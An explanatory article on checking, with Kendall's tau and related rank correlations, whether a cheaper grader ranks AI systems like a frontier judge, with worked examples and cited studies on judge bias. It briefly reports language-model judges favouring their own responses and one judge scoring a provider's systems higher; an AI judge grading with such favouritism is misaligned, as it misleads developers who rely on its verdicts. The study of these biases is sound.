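# Testing whether a cheaper grader ranks AI systems in the same order as a frontier judge: Kendall's tau and its significance on small sets of systems

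## What is being compared, and why a ranking can survive bad individual grades

Developers of AI models routinely use other AI models to grade them. In a typical evaluation, several systems (models, or pipelines built around them) respond to the same list of prompts or test questions, called items. A large language model, called the judge, then marks every response. Developers aggregate these verdicts into one score per system and rank the systems by score. They use the ranking to decide which model to release, or whether a change in training helped.

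Strong judges are expensive. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid $0.162 per proof for grading by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and $0.0016 for grading by GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at May 2026 prices. At those rates, grading ten systems on 500 items each costs about $810 with Opus 4.7 and $8 with GPT-OSS-120B. The cost recurs because a research group has to keep one judge fixed for a whole study, and a system that revises its own work needs a judgment at every round.

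Developers therefore look for a cheaper grader, which can be any method that scores outputs, not only a language model. The cheaper method being tested is the candidate grader, and the expensive one whose ranking it should reproduce is the reference judge. Both grade the same outputs, and the developer compares the two resulting rankings of the systems, usually with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

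The test concerns order alone. In an example from *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for grading against lists of criteria, Google's Gemini-3-Flash cost about a sixth as much as Anthropic's Sonnet-4.5. It gave three research assistants higher scores than Sonnet did and ranked them in the same order. A developer choosing among the three would have picked the same one with either judge, while a developer publishing the scores would have printed different numbers. Nobody established which judge's scores were better calibrated, and a ranking comparison cannot settle that. (Three systems have only six possible orders, so a single match is also weak evidence.)

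### How graders produce a number

*Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pointwise judging, where a prompted judge reads an item and scores one response at a time, from pairwise judging, where it picks the better of two. A pointwise prompt may ask for a number from 0 to 100 or a label from "very bad" to "very good". It may also ask whether the response is good, in which case the score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" divided by its combined probability for "yes" and "no". In pairwise judging, judges tend to favour a response for its position, so each pair needs grading in both orders. Comparing every pair of *n* systems on *m* items therefore takes *mn*(*n* − 1) calls. For ten systems and 500 items, that is 45,000 calls, compared with 5,000 for pointwise judging. Comparing every system with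 one fixed opponent instead reduces the number of pairwise calls.

A reward model is a language model trained to score a response to a prompt with a single number. Its training data typically consists of pairs of responses, with a human preference between them. The model writes no explanation and can be small.

Embedding graders need a reference answer to compare with the response. An encoder model turns each word or word fragment of both texts into a vector, and the grader computes cosine similarities, the cosines of the angles between vectors. BERTScore, a common version, combines these similarities into one score for the whole response. Simpler versions use one vector per text. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a score still measures resemblance to the reference answer.

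Word-overlap metrics also need a reference answer, and they count the n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that it shares with the response. BLEU is based on the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference, with a penalty for short responses. ROUGE, in its basic form, is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the response. Both measure wording rather than meaning. "The drug lowers blood pressure" shares four of its five words with "the drug raises blood pressure" but none with "this medicine reduces hypertension".

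Whichever grader is used, its pointwise scores are usually averaged for each system. Pairwise verdicts are used to compute a win rate or fit a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each system *i* a strength θ<sub>i</sub> so that *i* beats *j* with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

### Item-level and system-level agreement

Two graders can agree at two levels. Item-level agreement is how often they give the same verdict on single outputs or pairs of outputs. System-level agreement is how closely their rankings of whole systems match after their verdicts are aggregated. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026) measures both for two judges that count errors in the outputs of 14 models. For item-level agreement, it correlates the judges' counts output by output. For system-level agreement, it first averages each judge's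 counts for each model, then correlates the 14 pairs of averages.

A grader can make few errors on individual items and still rank the systems incorrectly, or make many errors and rank them correctly. Suppose a reference judge and a candidate grader each compare two systems on the same 500 items and pick a winner on each item. An error is any verdict by the candidate that differs from the reference judge's.

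| Pair | Reference judge's verdicts | Candidate grader's errors | Item-level agreement | Candidate grader's expected verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y, far apart | X wins 350 to 150 | 30%, at random | 70% | X wins 290 to 210 |
| V and W, close | V wins 260 to 240 | 30%, at random | 70% | V wins 254 to 246 |
| V and W, close | V wins 260 to 240 | 5%, all in favour of W | 95% | W wins 265 to 235 |

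If each verdict between X and Y has a 30% chance of flipping, X loses about 105 of its 350 wins and gains about 45 of Y's 150, which leaves it with about 290. The standard deviation of that count is √(500 × 0.3 × 0.7), or roughly 10. X would have to fall almost four standard deviations short to lose its majority, and the chance of that is below one in ten thousand, so the grader almost always ranks X above Y despite getting about 30% of the items wrong.

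The same random errors are more likely to reverse the order of V and W. They shrink the expected lead from 20 verdicts to eight, and the grader reverses the pair about one time in three. More items would reduce this risk, because random flips multiply the expected lead by a constant (here 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4) without changing its direction. With 20,000 items in the same proportions, the risk of a reversal falls below 1%.

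One-sided errors do not cancel out in this way. When 5% of the verdicts move from V to W, W wins, and by the same proportion on 20,000 items as on 500. This grader has 95% item-level agreement, against 70% for the random one, yet it reliably ranks V and W in the wrong order.

### Where the errors fall

In *JuStRank*, a benchmark that tests how well judges rank systems, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue against choosing a judge by its item-level accuracy. Their main argument is that accuracy benchmarks count a judge's mistakes without recording which systems' responses they fall on. A judge that unduly favours one system will misplace that system even if it makes very few mistakes on the others. They consider an even spread of errors across systems desirable in itself when the goal is ranking.

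*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) works out how much an uneven spread of errors can distort a ranking based on pass/fail scores. It defines judge bias as the average amount by which the judge's score for a system exceeds the true one. If the bias is the same for every system, the ranking does not change, however large the bias is. If it varies, item-level agreement does little to protect the ranking. At an agreement rate of *r*, a share 1 − *r* of the verdicts is wrong. In the worst case, all the wrong verdicts raise one system's score and lower another's, so the gap between the two moves by 2(1 − *r*). Only systems further apart than that are certain to keep their order. At 95% agreement, that means a gap of more than ten percentage points. Leading models often differ by only one to three points, which would require agreement of about 99% or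 more on every system.

This is a worst case, and real errors usually cancel in part. But Dorner and colleagues also describe a case where the order reverses completely without any favouritism. In their example, the task is a choice between two answers, and every system is right wherever the judge is right and sometimes where the judge is wrong. The judge then marks a system down exactly on the items where the system is right and the judge is wrong. The best system gets the most of these items right, so it comes last. A cheap grader risks this reversal when it marks much stronger systems by comparing their answers with its own.

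von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a way to measure the lopsidedness. They take the change in the winning margin between two systems when the candidate grader replaces the reference, and divide it by the number of errors. For V and W above, V's margin goes from +20 to −30 on 25 errors, which gives a score of 2 in W's favour, the maximum. They applied the idea to nine entries in a machine translation contest, with human ratings as the reference. The automatic metric COMET-22 pushed one of the two entries that people had put at the top well down the ranking, and placed another far higher than people had.

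Errors can also fall unevenly between easy and hard comparisons. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) simulated judges that all matched human verdicts on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The more the errors fell on pairs that were far apart in quality, the worse the ranking became, even though those judges did better on close pairs. This happens because, in the Bradley–Terry model, flipping a verdict changes the log-likelihood of a pair by the gap in strength between its members, which is nearly zero for a close pair. Brocai and Becker then had small language models rank 200 school texts by readability. When the two texts in a pair swapped places, Google's Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Yet their rankings matched the teachers' ranking about equally well, with correlations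 of 0.68 and 0.69.

In evaluations of actual systems, disagreement between judges sometimes changes the ranking and sometimes doesn't. In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well models follow several instructions at once, three judges marked the same responses from 14 models. Any two judges gave the same verdict on 94–96% of the individual criteria, but each judge passed about 90% of the criteria, and two judges passing 90% at random would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.53–0.64. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average, yet the three rankings were almost identical, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. The scores mostly shifted in the same direction: of the three judges, Claude Opus 4.6 gave 12 models their highest score, and GPT-5.5 gave 13 models their lowest. The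 models' average scores were also well spread out, from 53.0% to 76.5%.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found the opposite. They took 4,000 comparisons between nine systems from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors see two anonymous responses and vote for the better one, and had five judges decide them again. Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 depending on the judge. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which they ran with reasoning turned off, had the lowest tau. On a scale from 0 to 1, Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than the voters did and every other provider's systems lower. With only nine systems, the rank correlations could not distinguish this kind of bias from random error, but the breakdown by provider could.

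### Agreement with a frontier judge, with people and with the truth

A reference judge may itself be wrong, and a candidate grader that reproduces its ranking perfectly also reproduces its mistakes. In Han and Kim's data, the two judges whose rankings were closest to the voters' were cheap ones, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each with a tau of 0.89, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 reached 0.67. Opus scored Anthropic's systems about 0.10 above the voters' marks, and Haiku scored them about 0.10 below. A developer who used Opus as the reference judge would have counted the whole difference between the two against Haiku. Han and Kim stress that agreeing with the voters does not make a verdict correct either, since a visitor's vote records a preference.

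Judges also share errors, so high agreement between a cheap grader and an expensive one may partly reflect mistakes in common. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges contradicted the human label on 38 items of one language-inference test, where independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. Some of those items may simply be hard, or their labels doubtful. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges also repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, a cheaper and faster kind of grader. Other biases are specific to one judge. Arena (2026), the company that runs the voting site, found that language-model judges choose their own responses 70% more often than people do. If the systems being ranked include models from the reference judge's family, a candidate grader from another family may rank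 them differently for that reason alone.

Much of the published evidence on cheap graders uses a reference other than a frontier judge. Gera and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both compare their judges with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, which rested on more than 1.5 million votes by the time of Gao's study. Such results bear only indirectly on whether a cheap grader can replace an expensive one because, as Gera and colleagues note, two judges with the same correlation to the human ranking need not rank the systems alike. Suppose people rank four systems 1, 2, 3, 4, one grader swaps the top two, and another swaps the bottom two. Each grader disagrees with the human order on one of the six pairs, but the graders disagree with each other on two.

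## Computing Kendall's tau, with ties and a worked example

Kendall's tau, which the statistician Maurice Kendall introduced in 1938, compares two rankings by checking, for every pair of systems, whether both graders put the same one higher.

The made-up example below has six systems, A to F, scored by a reference judge and three candidate graders: a small judge (a cheaper language model), an embedding score and ROUGE-L. The two judges score from 0 to 100, and the other two graders score from 0 to 1. This difference in scale does not matter, because tau uses only the order of the scores. Each figure is a system's average over the same items.

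| System | Reference judge | Small judge | Embedding score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 88 | .86 | .21 |
| B | 79 | 84 | .88 | .24 |
| C | 74 | 80 | .84 | .24 |
| D | 73 | 81 | .87 | .28 |
| E | 65 | 77 | .83 | .26 |
| F | 51 | 70 | .80 | .19 |

### Counting the pairs

Six systems form 6 × 5/2 = 15 pairs. A pair is concordant if both graders order it the same way and discordant if they order it in opposite ways. If either grader gives the two systems equal scores, the pair is a tie and counts as neither.

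| Pair | Reference judge's lead for the first system | Small judge | Embedding score | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 3 | concordant | discordant | discordant |
| A, C | 8 | concordant | concordant | discordant |
| A, D | 9 | concordant | discordant | discordant |
| A, E | 17 | concordant | concordant | discordant |
| A, F | 31 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| B, C | 5 | concordant | concordant | tie |
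| B, D | 6 | concordant | concordant | discordant |
| B, E | 14 | concordant | concordant | discordant |
| B, F | 28 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| C, D | 1 | discordant | discordant | discordant |
| C, E | 9 | concordant | concordant | discordant |
| C, F | 23 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| D, E | 8 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
| D, F | 22 | concordant | concordant | concordant |
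| E, F | 14 | concordant | concordant | concordant |

With *C* concordant pairs, *D* discordant pairs and *n* systems, the basic formula is

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

The small judge has 14 concordant pairs and one discordant pair, so its tau is 13/15, or 0.867. The embedding score has 12 concordant pairs and three discordant pairs, so its tau is 9/15, or 0.60. ROUGE-L has six concordant pairs, eight discordant pairs and one tie, so its tau is −2/15, or −0.133. A grader that ordered the systems at random would have an average tau of zero, but with only six systems its tau would often be well above or below zero, so each of these values still needs a significance test.

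If there are no ties, tau converts directly into the share of pairs that the candidate grader reverses:

share of pairs reversed = (1 − τ)/2

This follows because a share *p* of concordant pairs leaves a share 1 − *p* of discordant ones, and the difference is 2*p* − 1. The embedding score's tau of 0.60 therefore means that it reverses 20% of the pairs, or three of 15. The other 80% match, so 0.60 should not be read as "60% right". Machine translation researchers often report the matching share itself, called pairwise accuracy. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) points out that this is the same statistic as tau on a different scale.

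Converting tau to a count of reversed pairs also makes published values easier to picture. The nine systems in Han and Kim's study form 36 pairs. The two best judges, each with a tau of 0.889, each reversed two pairs relative to the voters' ranking. The judges at 0.667 each reversed six, and GPT-6 Luna, at 0.167, reversed 15.

On a small set of systems, tau can take only a few values. Each reversed pair among six systems lowers it by 2/15, or 0.133, so no value lies between 0.867 and 1. A developer who requires a tau of at least 0.9 will therefore accept only an identical ranking.

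Tau also gives every reversal the same weight. The small judge's one error is on C and D, which the reference judge separates by one point and might reverse if it graded again. ROUGE-L reverses A and E, which are 17 points apart. Each of these reversals lowers tau by 0.133. Some variants of tau leave out pairs that the reference judge cannot reliably separate, but the standard version counts them all.

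### Ties

Graders often give equal scores when they score single outputs. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) lists several reasons from machine translation. Many translations are now free of errors and share the top score, human raters often count errors in whole numbers, and language-model judges tend to use only a few points of their scale. In data from a 2022 translation contest, a GPT-4 judge gave equal scores to 70% of pairs of German translations of the same English text, while COMET-22, a trained metric with a continuous output, tied about 1%.

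Whole systems tie much less often, because averages over hundreds of items rarely coincide. Ties still occur when a small test uses a coarse scale (50 pass/fail items allow only 51 different scores), when several systems reach the maximum, or when someone rounds the averages before ranking them. The tie between B and C under ROUGE-L may come from rounding. A third decimal might put B ahead, making ROUGE-L's tau −0.067, or C ahead, making it −0.20, so it is better to compute tau from unrounded averages.

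If ties remain, the basic formula goes by the name tau-a. The more common alternative, tau-b, changes the denominator:

τ<sub>b</sub> = (*C* − *D*) / √((*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>X</sub>)(*C* + *D* + *T*<sub>Y</sub>))

Here *T*<sub>X</sub> is the number of pairs that only the first grader ties, and *T*<sub>Y</sub> is the number that only the second ties. One bracket is the total number of pairs that the first grader separates, and the other is the total for the second grader. The reference judge separates all 15 pairs and ROUGE-L separates 14, so tau-b is −2/√(15 × 14), or −0.138, compared with a tau-a of −0.133.

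Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, explain that the two versions measure different things. Tau-a measures a grader's accuracy against a true ranking. Every pair in a true ranking has a right order, so a tied pair stays in the denominator as one the grader failed to order. Tau-a also equals the average tau over all the ways of breaking the ties, which here is the average of −0.067 and −0.20, or −0.133. Tau-b measures the agreement between two fallible graders when the true ranking is unknown. If one of them ties a pair, the other has no ordering to agree with, so the denominator shrinks. The difference is largest for a grader that gives every system the same score, which has a tau-a of 0 and an undefined tau-b.

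A reference judge is fallible, which is a reason to use tau-b. But a developer who needs the cheaper grader to reproduce the reference order has reason to count a tie as a failure, as tau-a does. With one tie in 15 pairs, the choice hardly matters. With many ties, reporting both values and the number of ties avoids having to choose.

Both tau-a and tau-b can rise when a grader ties systems instead of ranking them. Rounding the small judge's scores to the nearest five gives 90, 85, 80, 80, 75 and 70. The one discordant pair becomes a tie, so tau-a rises from 0.867 to 0.933 and tau-b from 0.867 to 0.966, even though rounding only removes information. Deutsch and colleagues found a more serious case in evaluations that compute tau-b separately for each item and then average the results. When they sorted one metric's scores into a few wide buckets, its average tau-b rose sharply because the metric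 now gave every system the same score on many of the hard items. Tau-b is undefined for those items, so they dropped out of the average.

Neither version gives credit for correctly predicting a tie. In an example from the same paper, people give four of six outputs the same score and rank the other two above them. One metric reproduces the four-way tie but swaps the top two outputs, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another metric gives six different scores, which breaks all six tied pairs but orders the other nine correctly. Their tau-b values are almost the same, 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues propose a form of pairwise accuracy that also counts a pair as correct when both graders tie it, and it gives the two metrics 0.93 and 0.60. The difference matters mostly for item-level agreement, where ties are common.

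The Python library SciPy computes tau-b by default and has no separate function for tau-a, since the two are equal when there are no ties. Its function accepts raw scores. If lower scores are better for only one grader, such as one that counts errors, that grader's scores must be negated first. Otherwise, perfect agreement will give a tau of −1.

### Spearman's rho and Pearson's correlation

Many studies report Spearman's rho instead of tau. It is also a rank correlation between −1 and 1, but it depends on how far each system moves. If *d* is the difference between a system's ranks under the two graders, and there are no ties, then

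ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The embedding score moves A from first place to third, B from second to first, C from third to fourth and D from fourth to second. The squared rank differences add up to 10, so Spearman's rho is 1 − 60/210, or 0.714. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores, rather than the ranks, follow a straight line.

| Candidate grader | Kendall's tau-b | Spearman's rho | Pearson's correlation |
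|---|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 0.867 | 0.943 | 0.980 |
| Embedding score | 0.600 | 0.714 | 0.889 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.138 | −0.058 | 0.339 |

All three are special cases of one formula, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, take from the statistician Henry Daniels. For each pair of systems *i* and *j*, let *a<sub>ij</sub>* describe the gap between them under one grader and *b<sub>ij</sub>* the gap under the other. The coefficient is

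Σ*a<sub>ij</sub>b<sub>ij</sub>* / √(Σ*a<sub>ij</sub>*² Σ*b<sub>ij</sub>*²)

The result is Pearson's correlation if the gaps are differences in score, Spearman's rho if they are differences in rank, and Kendall's tau-b if only their signs count (+1, −1, or 0 for a tie).

Rho is usually larger than tau because most disagreements are between systems close in rank, and swapping them lowers rho less than tau. Among six systems, one swap of neighbours lowers rho by 0.057 and tau by 0.133. For a large sample of normally distributed scores with a Pearson correlation of 0.9, the formulas in Xu and colleagues' paper give a rho of about 0.89 and a tau of about 0.71. In Han and Kim's study, judges with taus of 0.889, 0.667 and 0.167 had rhos of 0.967, 0.783 and 0.217. A grader with a rho of 0.8 in one paper may therefore be no better than one with a tau of 0.65 in another.

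Kendall's tau can't be converted exactly to Spearman's rho. For large *n*, the two must satisfy |3τ − 2ρ| ≤ 1, which *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (2015) traces to Daniels in 1950. Together with a second bound from 1951, this allows a tau of 0.60 to go with any rho from 0.40 to about 0.92. Rho can even be lower than tau. If a grader moved A from first place to last and kept the other five systems in order, tau would be 0.33 and rho 0.14, because rho squares each change in rank and so gives A's five-place drop more weight.

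Pearson's correlation can mislead in a different way. For ROUGE-L it is 0.34, which looks like weak agreement, even though ROUGE-L reverses more pairs than it orders correctly. The positive value comes entirely from F, which the reference judge scores far below the rest and ROUGE-L also ranks last. Without F, Pearson's correlation falls to −0.70. Tau-b also falls, from −0.14 to −0.74, because F supplied five of the six concordant pairs, but it was negative even with F included. Deutsch and colleagues give a similar example, in which one extreme point raises a noisy metric's Pearson correlation to 0.99 while Kendall's tau stays at 0.82. Pearson's correlation also penalizes a grader that orders every system correctly but scores the best ones close together at the top of its scale.

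Pearson's correlation has the advantage of using the size of the gaps between scores, which tau ignores. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, compared the coefficients on six collections of human ratings and 32 automatic metrics. They tested how well each coefficient could tell two metrics apart, and how stable its ranking of the metrics was when they split the items in half at random. Pearson's did best on both tests, followed by Spearman's and then Kendall's, but Kendall's tau changed less when they made a grader's scale coarser or finer. The results support reporting Pearson's correlation alongside tau but not in place of it, because a developer who wants to know whether a cheaper grader preserves the order needs a measure of order. When the two coefficients disagree as strongly as they do for ROUGE-L, a scatter plot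 of the scores will usually show why.

### Giving more weight to the top of the ranking

A developer choosing a model to release cares more about the order of the best systems than the order of the worst, but tau gives both equal weight. *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval* (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008) gives an example from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search systems. A procedure that checks only the top document each system returns produced a ranking with a tau of 0.733 against the full evaluation. Tau was 0.955 among the ten worst systems but −0.378 among the ten best, so the procedure put more pairs of the leading systems in the wrong order than in the right one.

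Their alternative, tau-AP, is named after average precision, a measure of search quality. It goes down the candidate grader's ranking from second place and checks each system only against those above it:

τ<sub>AP</sub> = (2/(*n* − 1)) × Σ<sub>*i*=2…*n*</sub> *C*(*i*)/(*i* − 1) − 1

*C*(*i*) is the number of systems above place *i* that the reference judge also ranks above the system in that place. The embedding score's order is B, D, A, C, E, F, and the calculation goes as follows:

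| Place | System | Systems above it | Correctly above it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | D | B | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | B, D | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 4 | C | B, D, A | 2 of 3 | 0.667 |
| 5 | E | B, D, A, C | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| 6 | F | B, D, A, C, E | 5 of 5 | 1 |

The shares average 0.733. Doubling that and subtracting 1 gives a tau-AP of 0.467, well below the ordinary tau of 0.60, because two of the three errors push the best system down to third place.

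Errors near the top lower tau-AP more because the shares there have small denominators. The small judge swaps the third and fourth systems, which gives a tau-AP of 0.867. Swapping A and B instead would have given 0.60, and swapping E and F would have given 0.92. Tau is 0.867 in all three cases. Yilmaz and colleagues prove that the two coefficients are equal on average when errors are spread evenly over the ranking. A tau-AP clearly below tau therefore suggests that errors are concentrated near the top, but doesn't prove it, since some unusual patterns of errors produce the same gap.

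Unlike tau, tau-AP depends on which ranking is the standard. If the embedding score were the standard and the reference judge the candidate, tau-AP would be 0.333. When neither ranking is the standard, Yilmaz and colleagues average the two directions, which here gives 0.40. The one-directional version fits a test of whether a cheap grader can replace a reference judge. Urbano and Marrero define versions of tau-AP for tied rankings that correspond to tau-a and tau-b.

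The choice of coefficient can decide which grader looks better. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) used two Anthropic models, the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, to label documents for relevance. It ranked search systems from three TREC collections by each model's labels and compared the results with rankings based on human labels. On the 2019 and 2021 collections, Haiku had the higher tau and Sonnet the higher tau-AP, but the differences were only 0.01 to 0.02, so neither judge clearly beat the other. On the 2020 collection, with 59 systems, Sonnet scored higher on both coefficients, but its lead was much larger on tau-AP (0.880 to 0.758) than on tau (0.952 to 0.917).

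### More than two graders

Kendall's W condenses the agreement among three or more graders into one number from 0 to 1. It starts by adding up the ranks that each system receives. If the graders agree, some systems collect very low totals and others very high ones, and if they disagree, the totals bunch together. With *m* graders, and *S* as the sum of the squared distances of the totals from their mean,

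*W* = 12*S* / (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*))

The ranks of A to F, summed over the reference judge, the small judge and the embedding score, are 5, 5, 11, 9, 15 and 18. Their mean is 10.5 and *S* is 139.5, so *W* is 0.886. Without ties, the average Spearman's rho over all pairs of graders is (*mW* − 1)/(*m* − 1), which here is 0.829. The average tau is lower, at 0.733.

A high *W* can therefore make agreement look closer than it is. In *Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), four frontier judges graded 23 models' answers to Brazilian judicial exams, and the judges' *W* was 0.984. The tau between two judges ranged from 0.897 to 0.945 and averaged 0.913. That is still strong agreement, but two judges typically ordered about 11 of the 253 pairs of models differently.

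One bad grader in a group can also go unnoticed in *W*. In the example, adding ROUGE-L to the other three graders lowers *W* to 0.62, after correcting for the tie. Four graders ranking at random would have an average *W* of 0.25, so 0.62 suggests fair agreement overall, even though ROUGE-L's ranking is slightly closer to the reverse of the reference judge's than to a match. *W* weights all graders equally, so a developer deciding whether one of them can replace the reference judge needs that grader's own tau with the reference.

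## Choosing the systems, the prompt format and the aggregation

The tau between two graders depends on which systems the developer includes, how the judge gives its verdicts, and how the developer combines those verdicts into one score per system.

### Changing only the grader

A fair comparison changes only the grader, so both graders need to see the same outputs on the same items, with the same grading criteria and, for graders that use them, the same reference answers. Otherwise tau will also reflect differences unrelated to the graders. Suppose a system passes 60% of items on average and each grader marks a different sample of 500. Each pass rate then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points from sampling alone, and the difference between the two graders' rates for that system has a standard deviation of about 3.1. That is enough to reverse the order of systems a few points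 apart, even if the two graders are the same model. Generating fresh outputs for each grader adds similar noise.

When several features change together, it is impossible to tell which one changed tau. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval are both benchmarks that use a language-model judge, but Arena Hard's developers reported closer agreement with people and credited their careful choice of test prompts. Arena Hard also had its judge compare responses on a five-point scale, while AlpacaEval asked only which response was better. To separate these effects, Gao and colleagues varied one feature at a time and compared the automatic rankings of 18 models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. They found that the Arena Hard prompts usually brought the ranking closer to the human one and that the five-point scale usually moved it further away.

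Studies with a human reference often cannot use the same prompts and responses for the judges and the humans. In JuStRank, the judges graded responses to 500 Arena Hard prompts, but the human votes concerned other prompts and responses because the public voting data did not include the texts. Gera and colleagues had to assume that the two sets of prompts were similar enough to compare the rankings. A developer with a reference judge avoids this problem because that judge can grade the same outputs as the candidate grader.

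The number of items also affects tau, and more than the number of systems does. Ferro (2017), in *What Does Affect the Correlation Among Evaluation Measures?*, combined standard search-engine components into 1,326 systems and ranked random samples of them with eight measures of search quality. The average tau between two measures was 0.67 with 10 queries, 0.79 with 50 and 0.81 with 70. Increasing the number of systems from 10 to 50 raised the average only from 0.75 to 0.76. With few items, noise in each system's score lowers tau, so a low tau on 10 items may be weak evidence against the candidate grader. Adding systems of the same kind makes tau more precise but hardly changes its average.

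### The range of quality

Adding systems of a different kind can change tau a great deal. In the example with systems A to F, the embedding score has a tau of 0.60 with the reference judge. F is far below the other systems, and the embedding score correctly orders all five pairs that include F. Without F, seven of the remaining ten pairs are concordant and the same three are discordant, so tau falls to 0.40. If E is also removed, tau falls to 0, because all three errors are among the six pairs formed by A, B, C and D.

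Adding weak systems has the opposite effect. Suppose a candidate grader reverses *D* pairs, and the developer adds systems so poor that both graders put them at the bottom in the same order. The number of errors stays at *D* while the number of pairs grows, so with *n* systems in total and no ties,

τ = 1 − 4*D* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

With three pairs in the wrong order, tau is 0.60 for six systems, 0.79 for eight and 0.91 for twelve. Adding six very weak systems would therefore raise the embedding score's tau above 0.9, a common threshold for treating two rankings as equivalent, even though the embedding score would still rank the best system third.

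Sanderson and Soboroff (2007), in *Problems with Kendall's Tau*, pointed out that in search engine research tau tends to be higher when the systems' scores cover a wide range, which makes decisions based on a fixed threshold less reliable than researchers had assumed. Ferro confirmed the pattern on a larger scale by removing the weakest quarter of the systems in each sample. With 50 queries and samples of 100 systems, tau fell for all 28 pairs of measures. It fell from 0.93 to 0.89 for the pair that agreed most closely, and from 0.64 to 0.46 for the pair that agreed least.

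However, the order of the 28 pairs hardly changed, and only two neighbours swapped places. The candidate graders in the running example also keep their order without F, with a tau-b of 0.80 for the small judge, 0.40 for the embedding score and −0.74 for ROUGE-L. Tau can therefore show which of several candidates is closest to the reference judge even when its absolute value depends heavily on the choice of systems. Ferro saw little benefit in removing weak systems for that purpose and warned that doing so makes experiments harder to reproduce. But his measures all used the same relevance labels. Language-model judges can favour particular systems, so the order of these judges may be less stable.

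A developer who wants to replace the reference judge also needs the value of tau itself, which applies only to systems like the ones in the test. A grader that will choose between versions of one model, a point or two apart, needs to be tested on such versions. A high tau on a set that runs from tiny models to frontier ones mostly shows that the grader can tell those extremes apart.

A single misplaced system can also dominate tau when there are few systems. Moving one system from first place to last, with the rest in order, lowers tau by 4/*n*, which is 0.67 for six systems, 0.40 for ten and 0.06 for 63. In JuStRank's data, GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking, but its median rank across the judges was 38th. An 11-place error lowers tau by about 0.01 among 63 systems and 0.33 among twelve.

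Recomputing tau with each system left out in turn reveals such cases. For the embedding score, tau is 0.80 when either A or D is left out, 0.60 for either B or C, and 0.40 for either E or F. The embedding score disagrees with the reference judge mostly because it places D too high and A too low.

### Agreement among the best systems

Weak systems can hide poor agreement at the top of a ranking. This was the central issue in a dispute over the 2024 TREC evaluation of search systems, in which each system returned 100 passages for each of 301 queries. Upadhyay and colleagues ranked 75 systems by human relevance labels and by labels from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to label passages for relevance. They found a tau of 0.89 between the two rankings and concluded that UMBRELA's judgments "can replace fully manual judgments to accurately capture run-level effectiveness". A run is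 the set of results that one system submits.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, recomputed tau for the systems that people had ranked highest. They also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA as a component.

| Systems compared | Tau for the systems as submitted | Tau if every system uses UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
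| All 75 | 0.89 | – |
| Top 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | – | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | – | −0.40 |

UMBRELA agreed less with the human ranking among the top systems. If there were no ties, the tau values for the submitted systems imply that UMBRELA reversed about 150 of the 2,775 pairs among all 75 systems. All but about 15 of those reversals were among the top 60, so UMBRELA correctly ordered almost all of the 1,005 pairs that included a bottom-15 system. Among the top 20, it reversed about a quarter of the 190 pairs. The system UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the system humans ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's.

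A researcher who claims to have improved on the best existing system relies on those pairs. But the drop to 0.51 does not show that UMBRELA was wrong about them, because human assessors labelled only 27 of the 301 queries and the results had no error bars. With so few queries, another sample might have changed the human order of the leading systems too. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge this and argue that such evidence is too weak to justify dropping human assessors. They also note that Faggioli and colleagues found a similar tau of 0.86 in 2023, using GPT-3.5 as the judge, but advised against replacing people, the opposite of the conclusion drawn from UMBRELA's results.

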